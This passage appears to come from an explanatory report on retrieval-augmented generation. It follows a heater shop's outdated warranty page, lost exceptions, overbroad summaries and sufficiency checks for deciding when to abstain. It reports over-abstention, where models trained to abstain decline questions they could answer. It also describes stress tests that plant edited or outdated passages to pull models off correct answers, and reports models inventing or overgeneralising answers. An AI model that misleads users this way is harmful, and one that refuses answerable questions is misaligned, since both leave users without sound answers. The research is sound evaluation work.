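Suppose the old warranty page has a similarity of 0.90 and the new one 0.89, so ordinary search puts the old page first. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the new page has a fit of 1 and the old page a fit of e^(−1), or about 0.37. The new page then scores 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.945, and the old page scores 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.635.

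Nam and colleagues tested this on 12,000 artificial questions about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service, with several versions of each document. On a ranking measure that reaches 1 when the right documents are at the top of the list, plain keyword search scored 0.21 and their weighted version 0.28. A filter that excluded documents with the wrong dates scored only 0.17, worse than ignoring dates. But a filter given the true dates scored 0.33, the best result. The ordinary filter therefore probably scored poorly because its dates were unreliable, as a filter with a wrong date removes the right document from the results entirely.

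This would also explain why *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) makes the opposite recommendation, that systems should treat validity as a strict requirement. In their test on 312 questions about German statutes, filtering by the date in force substantially improved the answers. Statutes come with exact dates of entry into force. A shop whose policy pages have no dates, or only the date of the last edit, however minor, would do better to start with weighting.

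### Tests with old and new versions in one index

Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, measured how much confusion between document versions reduces accuracy. They indexed 34 technical documents together, including 13 versions of the manual for one part of Node.js, a widely used programming tool. Ordinary RAG answered 58 of 100 questions correctly, while a system that tracked versions and searched only the relevant one when a question called for it answered 90 correctly. On the 20 questions that depended on a particular version, ordinary RAG scored 55% and the version-tracking system scored 100%. The gain was much smaller with a weaker language model, from 47 correct answers to 55.

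Retrieving both the old and current versions of a fact can also lead a model to invent an answer. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tested a memory system for AI agents that marks a fact as superseded when a new value arrives. Without the marking, accuracy on changing facts fell from 99% to 33%, about the same as plain RAG. The rate of invented answers rose from 4% to 25%, because the model received both values, could not determine which was current, and made up an answer. *HoH* (2025), a much larger test in which a mock search engine drew on 219,463 current and historical documents, also found that outdated text often led models to give confident wrong answers.

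*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end *Chevron* deference, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. For each reversal, the index held one current document and two outdated ones. The researchers tried a re-ranking step that weighted similarity and recency equally and added a small bonus for wording that signals a replacement.

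With correct dates, this step lowered the rate of wrong answers in law and medicine by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but 53% to 61% of answers were still wrong, depending on the subject and the model. When the researchers supplied incorrect dates, the step never chose the current document. The shop would therefore gain more from removing the one-year warranty page than from relying on a ranking formula to place it low in the results.

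### When a misleading passage replaces a correct answer

A model that can answer a question correctly without documents might still do so when given a passage that contains an error. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 systems. They first asked each system questions without documents and noted which ones it answered correctly. Then they asked again and supplied a passage in which they had edited one statement to support a particular wrong answer. In one case, they replaced the video game *Tomb Raider* with *Uncharted*.

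The systems received one of two instructions. The soft version let them rely on their own knowledge when the documents conflicted with it. The strict version told them to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if the documents seemed mistaken. The researchers then calculated

misleading rate = questions where the system switched to the planted answer ÷ questions it had answered correctly without documents.

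On one set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 had a misleading rate of about 8% under the soft instruction and 20% under the strict one. Across all 15 systems, the strict instruction raised the average rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on the three main question sets, to between 30% and 37%. This increase is expected, because the strict instruction told models to trust the documents. But in a separate check of 500 questions, it did not clearly help two small models correct answers they had got wrong on their own.

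RAG-Stress shows that a fluent, relevant passage can override a model's correct knowledge, and that a common kind of instruction makes this more likely. Its percentages do not carry over to outdated documents, because the planted statements had never been true. A model may well have learned the old version of a real rule during training, so its learned answer would match the outdated document and there would be no correct answer to override. The systems also received fixed passages, so the study cannot show how often a search would return a misleading one.

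Ahmed and colleagues provide the more direct evidence because they based their outdated documents on real guidance. On medical questions that the models could answer unaided, an outdated document made the small model Llama-3.1-8B wrong 30% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B wrong 37% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. These figures come from only about 50 questions per model. GPT-5.5, a more capable model, was also vulnerable, abandoning 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document.

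The same tendency to follow documents helps when they are current. Given up-to-date medical guidance, the models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without it. An organisation that told its assistant to distrust documents would lose this benefit, including when a new safety warning should override what the model learned earlier.

Both studies count only questions that a model could answer without help. A question about the shop's warranty is unlikely to qualify, because a model has probably never learned one shop's terms. If the search returns only the one-year page, the model has no better knowledge to use, whatever its instructions.

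The old page itself can state when its guidance stopped applying. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old guidance with two different question dates, one while the guidance was valid and one after it had been replaced. Given only the dates, the large model Qwen2.5-72B correctly changed its answer in 6 of 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When a sentence in the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen did so in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. Smaller models improved much less.

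If the shop has to keep its old warranty page, it should add a sentence such as "This one-year term ended on 1 October 2026 and the warranty is now two years" to every passage that states the old term. A note at the top of the page could end up in a different passage when the software splits the text, and the model would then receive the old term without the correction.

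## Exceptions and qualifications lost between the documents and the answer

Splitting a document into passages can separate a current rule from its exception, just as it can separate an old warranty term from its correction. The answer then leaves out the part that applies to the reader, even though the index is up to date and contains everything they need.

People often say that such an answer lacks nuance, which is too vague for a reviewer to check. It helps to define nuance as five things a reviewer can look for in a source: conditions, exceptions, the group a claim applies to, how certain the claim is, and disagreement with other sources. Suppose the heater shop's installation guide contains this invented paragraph:

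> The H4 is suitable for bathrooms if an electrician fixes it at least 60 cm from the bath. This does not apply to units made before March 2024, which have no splash guard. The manufacturer expects that owners can add a guard to most of those units but has not finished testing. Two of our installers advise against it.

| Kind of nuance | What the guide states | An answer that loses it |
|---|---|---|
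| Condition | An electrician must fix the heater at least 60 cm from the bath | The H4 is suitable for bathrooms. |
| Exception | The rule does not cover units made before March 2024 | Any H4 is suitable if an electrician fixes it 60 cm from the bath. |
| Group | The rule is about the H4 | Our heaters are suitable for bathrooms if an electrician fits them. |
| Certainty | The manufacturer has not finished testing the guard | Owners of older units can add a guard. |
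| Disagreement | Two installers advise against adding a guard | The manufacturer expects most older units to take a guard. |

### How a rule loses its exception

Suppose a customer with an H4 made in 2023 asks, "Can I use my H4 in the bathroom?" The software has split the guide after the first sentence, separating the rule on bathroom use from its exception. The second passage begins "This does not apply to units made before March 2024" and mentions neither the H4 nor bathrooms, so the search ranks it far below the rule, and only the rule reaches the model.

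If the designer raises the number of passages retrieved, the system may include the exception along with a dozen other passages about bathrooms, fans and electricians. The model then has to link the word "this" in the exception to the rule about the H4. Even if the rule and the exception are in the same passage, the model may shorten them to "Yes, the H4 is suitable for bathrooms."

The customer reads the same reply in all three cases, but each needs a different fix. Overlapping neighbouring passages would probably fix the bad cut here, because the two sentences are adjacent, but it would not help if the exception were in an appendix 20 pages later. Retrieving more passages or improving the search would help with the low ranking, and a better model or clearer instructions would help with the writing. The shop could also rewrite the exception as "H4 heaters made before March 2024 are not suitable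 for bathrooms", which makes sense even if the software separates it from the surrounding text.

### A medical test of each stage

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much essential information is lost at each stage. The study used 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, answered every question with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. With retrieval, the models received 16 passages from sources such as research articles, clinical guidelines and medical textbooks.

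Each question came with an expert's answer, broken into separate statements. The researchers used only the must-have statements, the ones a correct answer needs. There were 1,925 of these, or about ten per question. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements:

- 30,800 on whether a passage supported a must-have statement
- 26,032 on whether a model's reference came from a particular passage
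- 15,970 on whether a statement in an answer was true
- 7,700 on whether an answer covered a must-have statement

The researchers counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one must-have statement, even partly. They used three measures of the search, where k is the number of passages retrieved:

precision@k = relevant passages among the top k ÷ k

miss@k = questions with no relevant passage in the top k ÷ all questions

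coverage@k = must-have statements supported by at least one of the top k passages ÷ all must-have statements

Retrieval coverage, the last of these, matters most for omissions. Suppose a complete answer about the H4 needs four facts and the search returns five passages. Two state that the H4 is suitable for bathrooms, and the other three are irrelevant. Precision is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%, but coverage is only 1 ÷ 4 = 25%, because both relevant passages support the same fact. Replacing an irrelevant passage with a third that states this fact would raise precision to 60% and leave coverage at 25%.

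| Measure, with 16 passages | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Retrieval coverage | 40% | 26% | 33% |

For a typical question with ten must-have statements, the passages supported about three. Precision was low, with 78% of the passages supporting none of the must-have statements, though a passage could do so and still discuss the right disease.

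### What the models did with the passages

The models also did not cite much of the relevant material they received. Kim and colleagues treated a passage as selected if the model cited it. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages available (its recall), and 41% of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant (its precision). Llama's precision was similar at 43%, but its recall was only 28%. A model can use a passage without citing it, so recall probably understates what the models took from their sources.

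Retrieval slightly reduced completeness. The share of answers that covered every must-have statement fell by 2.5 percentage points for both models, which is five answers out of 200. The average share of must-have statements covered fell by 5.4 points for Llama but only 0.4 for GPT-4o, too little to count as a real change. The more useful result is how coverage of a statement depended on what happened to its supporting passage:

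| Supporting passage | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama without retrieval | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

Retrieval helped when the search found the evidence and the models cited it. Otherwise, the models left out facts they had included when answering without documents. Kim and colleagues suggest that the other passages distracted the models.

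The models could often make up for a failed search because they had learned a lot of medicine in training. GPT-4o still covered 62% of the must-have statements that no passage supported. A model has no knowledge of the shop's installation guide from training, so the shop's answers would probably be far less complete with the same retrieval coverage.

Some errors came from applying a figure outside its original setting. When a patient asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg. Several retrieved studies had used 400 mg as a standard single adult dose, but they had other purposes and did not establish it as the safest amount. In another case, GPT-4o without retrieval had correctly treated a hormone level of 28 as normal. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that did not apply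 to the patient in the question.

### Filtering passages and rewriting questions

To address the retrieval problems described in the same paper, the researchers added a filter that removes irrelevant passages and a step that rewrites the question. In the rewriting step, the model drafts an answer and the system searches with that draft. For example, a draft about the H4 might mention splash guards, which would make the search more likely to find the exception. On one set of exam questions, rewriting raised the share of passages that the filter classed as relevant from 13% to 32%.

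With both steps, Llama scored up to 12 percentage points higher on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, than it did without retrieval. Most of that gain came from ordinary retrieval. Llama scored 52.8% without retrieval, 62.0% with 32 ordinary passages and 64.8% with the two steps added. The steps helped much more on another set, MedQA, where 16 ordinary passages lowered Llama's score from 67.2% to 66.0% and the two steps raised it to 76.2%. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MedMCQA and did not improve on three sets where it already did well.

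These scores are evidence that better retrieval helps a model choose the right option, but they do not measure whether a written answer would keep its exceptions. The filter could also remove some exceptions. After training on the experts' judgements, it kept about 66% of the relevant passages. GPT-4o, used as a filter without that training, kept only 32%. An organisation that adds a filter should check which exceptions the filter removes as well as whether answers improve on average.

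### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and are well behind current models, so their error rates are a poor guide to a system bought today. More recent work suggests that capable models can keep a good deal of nuance once they have the right document. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts on research papers about microbes and cancer. An LLM judge checked the models' long answers to 75 questions against a reference that combined three experts' answers. The models captured most of the key points and rated the strength of the evidence much as the experts did.

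The models also tended to name the same limitations of a paper, whereas the experts named different, complementary ones. Asking a second model what the first missed may therefore add less than asking a second expert.

Model choice also mattered in a live system. ChatEurope (2026), a chatbot run by European media organisations, answers questions about the EU using only its partners' news articles. It received almost 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. The team first used the fastest model available and found that its answers left out details from the articles. They report a clear improvement after switching to a slower, more capable model. The team was assessing its own product and gives no figures, but an improvement from changing the model is consistent with details being lost when the answer is written.

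### Incomplete answers and failures to abstain

An answer that omits an exception can look much like one that the system should not have given at all. Leung and colleagues list these as separate errors. An incomplete answer contains correct information from the documents but lacks critical details. An abstention failure occurs when the system answers a question that the documents do not settle.

One question asked how a company's dividend reflected its strong financial performance. The system listed the company's income and profit but didn't explain that the dividend showed a healthy cash flow. The answer was incomplete, and adding that explanation would fix it. Another question asked how much a different company had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, yet the system replied that the company had not raised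 any funds. This was an abstention failure, meaning that the system answered when it should have declined to. Adding detail would not have helped, because the system had no basis for its answer.

If the model received the exception about older H4 units and left it out, the answer is incomplete. If the search never found the exception, the answer may be word for word the same, but on the list it would count as a retrieval or splitting error. A reviewer therefore needs to see the retrieved passages, and sometimes the original document, to know what to repair.

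Leung and colleagues also tried cutting documents at sentence boundaries and giving the model more passages. The number of wrong answers on their English test set fell from 832 to 534.

| Main cause of the wrong answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting separated a passage from its context | 207 | 78 |
| Search missed the passage | 229 | 122 |
| Incomplete answer | 17 | 26 |
| Abstention failure | 6 | 5 |

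The LLM judge's labels are rough, so the small rise in incomplete answers could be chance. It could also mean that some questions that used to fail during search now fail during writing. The count includes only answers that the judge marked wrong by comparison with a reference answer, so if the reference answer left out an exception, the system could leave it out too and still pass.

### Summaries that claim more than the source

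A model can also lose nuance without dropping a whole sentence. Suppose a test report states that H4 heaters with an added guard "stayed dry in 18 of 20 bathrooms". An answer could broaden this in three ways:

- "H4 heaters with a guard stayed dry in bathrooms" drops the number, so readers may assume it means all of them.
- "H4 heaters with a guard stay dry in 18 of 20 bathrooms" turns the result of one test into a claim about heaters in general.
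- "Owners should add a guard" turns a finding into advice.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for these three changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They were given the source text, so any loss occurred when they wrote the summaries.

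Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad claim of this kind. When asked simply to summarise them, ChatGPT-4o made at least one such claim in 65 of its summaries. The number rose to 75 when it was asked to work step by step, and to 80 when it was asked to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models tested with different prompts, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Organisations should therefore test an instruction such as "be accurate" before relying on it.

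The researchers compared the models' summaries of full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts summarise medical research for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

Changing "reduced" to "reduces" was enough for a summary to be counted, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim, so these figures do not show that most of the summaries were harmful. Summaries from the Claude models they tested did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect, so not every language model has this problem. Several newer models did worse than older ones, but the newest dated from early 2025, and the trend may not have continued.

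The harm a broad claim does also depends on how readers understand it. A follow-up study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", and found that the groups' interpretations differed. A sentence that a specialist approves, reading it as a rough tendency, may therefore still mislead a member of the public.

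### When sources disagree

When two warranty pages from different years conflict because one has replaced the other, the system should use the one in force. The manufacturer and the installers also disagree about splash guards, but both of their views are current. An answer that picks one view can cite it correctly and still leave out the dispute, as Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity did when people asked about the symptoms of disputed diagnoses.

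Giving a model more text does not necessarily solve this. *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026) found that literature reviews written by language models tended to pile up summaries of individual papers, particularly when the models could take in a lot of text at once. The models did not match the analysis of human researchers, who used their knowledge of the subject to find patterns and contradictions. A literature review is harder to write than a reply about a heater, but the installers' objection could be lost in the same way if the model summarises each passage without comparing it with the others.

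A model can also drop one side of a dispute that appears in a single source. When Czech Radio asked Microsoft's Copilot what China exports, the reply referred to an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but gave only one of them.

That reply comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. It reports a test by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, in which journalists graded 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity produced in May and June 2025. One criterion was context, meaning whether an answer included enough information and relevant perspectives to be complete and not misleading for a non-expert.

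The journalists found significant problems with context in 14% of answers. The rate was 23% for Copilot and around 10% for each of the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought Copilot did worse because it gave the shortest answers. Rates ranged from 4% to 24% across broadcasters, possibly in part because the journalists applied the scale differently.

One ChatGPT answer shows how a missing detail can reverse the impression a number gives. It stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. The source covered 219 events, but only 29 had enough information for a detailed investigation. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

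Answers also left out how certain their sources were. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini reported only that the agency had estimated the toll could exceed 10,000.

On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems with context fell from 22% in December 2024 to 13% in the later round. Gemini's share fell from 36% to 5%, while Copilot's and Perplexity's barely changed. These comparisons use only 362 answers from the earlier round and 237 from the later one. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July report on an EBU event, still cites the 2025 results, although the assistants have changed a good deal since then.

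A more recent British test points to some of the same problems. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the fact-checking organisation Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually correct, but Full Fact's chief executive said they were often incomplete, short of context or poorly sourced. Asked how many migrants reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year, Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526 and answered 12,210. The total ran to 1 August, so the answer included a day outside the period.

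### Deciding which omissions matter

A reasonable objection is that every useful answer leaves things out. The shop's customer asked a short question and doesn't want to read the installation guide. If the assistant lists every exception, she may miss the one that applies to her. In the broadcasters' test, several organisations complained that Perplexity gave so many sources that users would struggle to check them.

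A complete answer needs only the facts that would change what the reader does next. To test an omission, a reviewer can write down what the reader will probably do after reading the answer, then check whether adding the missing fact would change that. The owner of a 2023 heater would probably have it fitted in her bathroom after reading "Yes, the H4 is suitable." She would not if she knew that the rule excludes units made before March 2024, so her answer should include that exception. The installers' disagreement matters only if she is thinking of adding a guard, and the owner of a 2025 unit needs neither fact.

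Kim and colleagues made a similar distinction when they counted must-have statements and ignored nice-to-have ones. Their experts agreed fairly well on whether an answer covered a given must-have statement (0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed less on whether statements were true (0.51). But the must-have list already existed when the experts started, and GPT-4o had chosen the ones for the exam-style questions. The agreement score therefore shows that people can check an answer against such a list, but not that they would agree on what belongs in it.

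The test works less well for news. Few readers would act differently if told that climate change intensified 11% of all recorded events rather than 86% of those investigated, but the lower figure would leave them with a false belief. The broadcasters' criterion, that an answer should be complete and not mislead, suits news better. Most questions to a shop or a staff help desk come before a decision, so the likely action is easier to identify.

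The assistant often does not know the reader's circumstances. The question about the H4 does not include the heater's date of manufacture, which affects the answer. The assistant could reply that the H4 is suitable if an electrician fixes it at least 60 cm from the bath, unless the heater was made before March 2024. If there were ten exceptions, the assistant would do better to ask for the model and date of manufacture first.

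## When the retrieved passages are enough to answer

An assistant that asks for a heater's date of manufacture has recognised that it cannot answer yet. To recognise this reliably, a system needs a way to test whether its passages contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that much later work builds on.

By their definition, a question and its passages have sufficient context if and only if some answer would be plausible given the information in the passages. An answer is plausible if it could answer that question, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a place. Applying the definition does not require knowing the correct answer, so a live system, which has no answer key, can use it when deciding whether to reply.

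### Sufficient, relevant and supported

A passage can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) use the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that the error appears when someone mistypes an address or moves a page is relevant but doesn't name a laboratory. A passage saying that room 404 was at CERN is sufficient, even if the story is a myth.

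Sufficiency also differs from entailment, which is whether the passages support a given answer. A checker needs an answer beforehand to test entailment, but to test sufficiency it only has to establish that the passages lead to an answer. If the reference answer is about one John Smith and the passages describe another, the passages can still be sufficient even though they do not entail the reference answer.

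Under the paper's strict test, a model may combine facts from the passages but may not invent the link between them. In one example, the question is which country Ali lives in. The passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient on its own, because Paris could be in France or Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. In another example, the passages state that Bob's mother was born in New York, which does not establish where Bob was born. They become sufficient if they also state that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

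### What the 2024 tests found

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult cases by hand and tested whether a language model could reproduce the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of them. An entailment model matched 83%, although it had the reference answers and Gemini did not.

The researchers also measured how often models abstained with and without retrieved passages:

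| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this fall is welcome, since retrieval is meant to let models answer more questions. But it is worrying that insufficient passages can lead a model to give more wrong answers. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no passages and 66.1% when given insufficient ones.

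Models also answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient context. Some of these were yes/no questions, where a guess is right half the time. In others, the model had learned the answer, or the one fact missing from the passages, in training.

These models are two years old, so the figures are best read as a baseline.

### Combining the rater's label with the model's confidence

If a system abstained whenever the rater found the context insufficient, it would discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the rater's label with the model's own confidence:

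1. Software cuts the retrieved text into pieces of 1,600 tokens, and a small rating model labels each one. If any piece is sufficient by itself, the label is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
2. The answering model gives its two most likely answers, with a probability for each. The system keeps the likelier answer and treats its probability as the model's confidence.
3. A logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, turns the label and the confidence into a probability that the answer is wrong. The researchers fit its weights on questions with known answers.
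4. The system gives the answer if this probability is below a chosen limit, and abstains if it is not.

The formula in step 3 has the form

probability of a wrong answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a + b × confidence + c × label.

Suppose the fitted weights are a = 2, b = −3 and c = −1, and the shop sets the limit at 30%. These invented numbers show how the two signals can compensate for each other.

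| Confidence | Rater's label | Probability of a wrong answer | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Sufficient (1) | 20% | Answers |
| 0.80 | Insufficient (0) | 40% | Abstains |
| 0.98 | Insufficient (0) | 28% | Answers |

Step 1 can miss answers that are split across pieces of text. If one piece names Bob's mother and another describes where her children were born, the label is 0 because neither is sufficient by itself, even though the two together answer the question.

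Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. If the shop's assistant answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 63 right, its coverage is 70% and its selective accuracy is 90%. A stricter limit usually raises selective accuracy and lowers coverage, so the shop might choose a strict limit for questions about electrical safety and a loose one for questions about opening hours.

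At about 70% coverage, adding the label to confidence raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's selective accuracy by over 5% on one set of questions. For Gemma on a harder set, the label made no difference because its fitted weight was zero.

### Naming the missing fact

A system can also work out what the retrieved passages lack and search for it. In *S2G-RAG*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this. If a user asks in which country the director of *Home Alone* was born, the system may first find that the director is Chris Columbus. The model then marks the evidence as insufficient and lists his country of birth as missing, and the system includes this in its next search. The system can repeat this for up to four searches.

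On a set of questions that each need several documents, the system answered 43.3% correctly with the judging model and 27.5% without it. The judging model wrongly rated the evidence as sufficient in 6.44% of cases. It rated the evidence as insufficient in 31.60% of cases where the search had already found all the necessary documents. For a shop, searching too much is probably better than answering too soon, because an unnecessary search takes a second or so, while a premature answer could leave a customer without her refund.

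*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) presents RINSE, a checker that scores retrieved passages for three kinds of gap and adds up the scores. The passages may omit part of what the question asks for, stay on topic without giving an answer, or spread the answer so that no single passage is enough. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, RINSE ranked the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. The commercial model GPT-6 Luna scored 78.4% when asked directly whether the passages were sufficient.

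That lead depends partly on the scoring. GPT-6 Luna answered only yes or no, so it often gave both sets the same label and received half a point. On passages from real search tools, the two systems scored almost the same, at 81.3% and 80.0%. RINSE's clearer advantage is that it runs on the organisation's own hardware in about 37 milliseconds.

Chen and colleagues also used RINSE to decide whether to pass a question on to 12 small and medium-sized models, which they had instructed to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Without RINSE, the models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. RINSE lowered the average from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also lowered the share of answerable questions they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%.

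### How often newer models abstain

Abstention rates are easier to compare if you know what each study counts as abstaining. The scoring instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) count an answer as abstaining if it expresses high uncertainty or points out a problem with the question. Mohammadi's stricter rules in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) still count "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" as a claim about X.

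*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) excludes another kind of reply. It tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*, using wiki pages from before April 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 were about later additions to the game, including one on how many armour points copper horse armour provides. Gemma 4 31B replied that its passages listed only other materials and that it would need to know whether copper armour existed. Qwen3 32B replied that copper armour was "not a recognized item" and provided 0 points, when the correct answer is 4.

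Thakur and colleagues classify Qwen's reply as a premise denial rather than an abstention, because the lack of a page about something does not prove that it is missing from the game. The shop's assistant could make the same mistake. If a plumber asks how long the trade returns period is and the assistant finds no page about it, it might reply that the shop has none.

| | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
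|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained correctly on unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

Retrieval made models abstain more here, but less in the 2024 tests. One reason is that this table includes abstentions only on unanswerable questions, while the earlier figures include questions that retrieval helped the models answer.

Further searching barely improved accuracy and lowered the rate of correct abstention by ten percentage points. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After more searching, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The study cannot establish whether the extra searches or the extra text caused the overall fall in correct abstention.

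Neither larger nor newer models abstained significantly more often, so upgrading may not fix the problem. Training a model to abstain can make it decline questions it could answer. After such training, one small model's correct abstention rate rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) calls this over-abstention and also found it in some models without special training.

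Studies differ on how much a plain instruction helps. Mohammadi gave two models short reference texts and three-part questions that the texts often covered only partly. Without guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the text and to say so where it did not cover something, and the rates fell to 0% and 6%. With a stronger LLM judge, the rates were 2% and 9%.

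*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on questions from real company systems. On 227 questions whose documents were on topic but insufficient, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 13 models, declined to answer 42.7% of the time. The worst model declined 6.6% of the time. Where questions came with explicit rules for handling gaps and conflicts, all 13 models were better at recognising conflicting documents, but only two declined significantly more often when information was missing. The researchers did not assign the rules at random, so other differences between the questions may have affected this comparison.

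The type of gap probably explains much of the disagreement. Mohammadi wrote his questions so that each part depended on separate knowledge, which makes an uncovered part easy to spot. The company questions came with related documents and a list of other instructions. Most workplace questions are probably more like the company questions, although newer models may do better.

### When a wrong passage is sufficient

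All these methods look for a gap between the question and the passages. The plumber's question has no such gap, because the 30-day rule makes "No" a plausible answer. The context is therefore sufficient, and a system that lists missing items would find none.

Joren and colleagues deliberately defined sufficiency so that passages can be sufficient even if the answer in them is wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured the effect of such errors on three small models. When he removed the passages with the answer and told the models to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered at most 1% of the questions. When he left in a passage but replaced the correct name or number with a wrong one, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the error.

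Setiawan also had each model answer from memory and abstain if that answer conflicted with the one based on the passages. This reduced the rate from 41.6% to 13.3%, but the models then answered only 33.4% of questions with good passages, down from 79.3%. The check would not help the plumber, because the model has no memory of the 60-day allowance to compare with the passage.

A usable fact can also stop a model from flagging a gap that it would otherwise flag. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added unsupported statements to maths problems. One problem asked for a total in dollars. When the added statement was that Jones was born in Ohio, a model replied that the problem gave no financial information. When the statement was that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied by 14 and answered $42, without mentioning that the original problem gave no price.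 Across four models, usable statements led to a drop of 8 to 30 percentage points in how often models flagged a problem.

The models reasonably accepted a price that the question supplied, and Madiraju did not tell them to reject it. The experiment therefore does not show that they failed at checking. It suggests that models raise a concern mainly when they have nothing to base an answer on, and the shop's assistant can base its answer on the 30-day rule.

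### Two shops with the same documents

Better models cannot remove this limit as long as they read only the documents. The argument has five premises:

1. Two shops have identical documents, including the 30-day rule.
2. Managers at one shop give trade customers 60 days, and managers at the other do not. Nobody at either shop has written this down.
3. Each shop's assistant reads only the documents and the customer's question, so a plumber who asks the same question at both shops gives both assistants the same text.
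4. The same system, given the same text, produces the same answer.
5. "You can return it" is false at one shop, and "You cannot return it" is false at the other.

It follows that any flat answer, meaning a yes or no with no conditions, is wrong at one of the shops.

Premise 4 needs a small correction because language models choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. If the assistant answers "no" with probability p and "yes" otherwise, it is wrong with probability p at the shop with the allowance and 1 − p at the other. These probabilities add up to 1, so randomness can lower the error rate at one shop only by raising it at the other.

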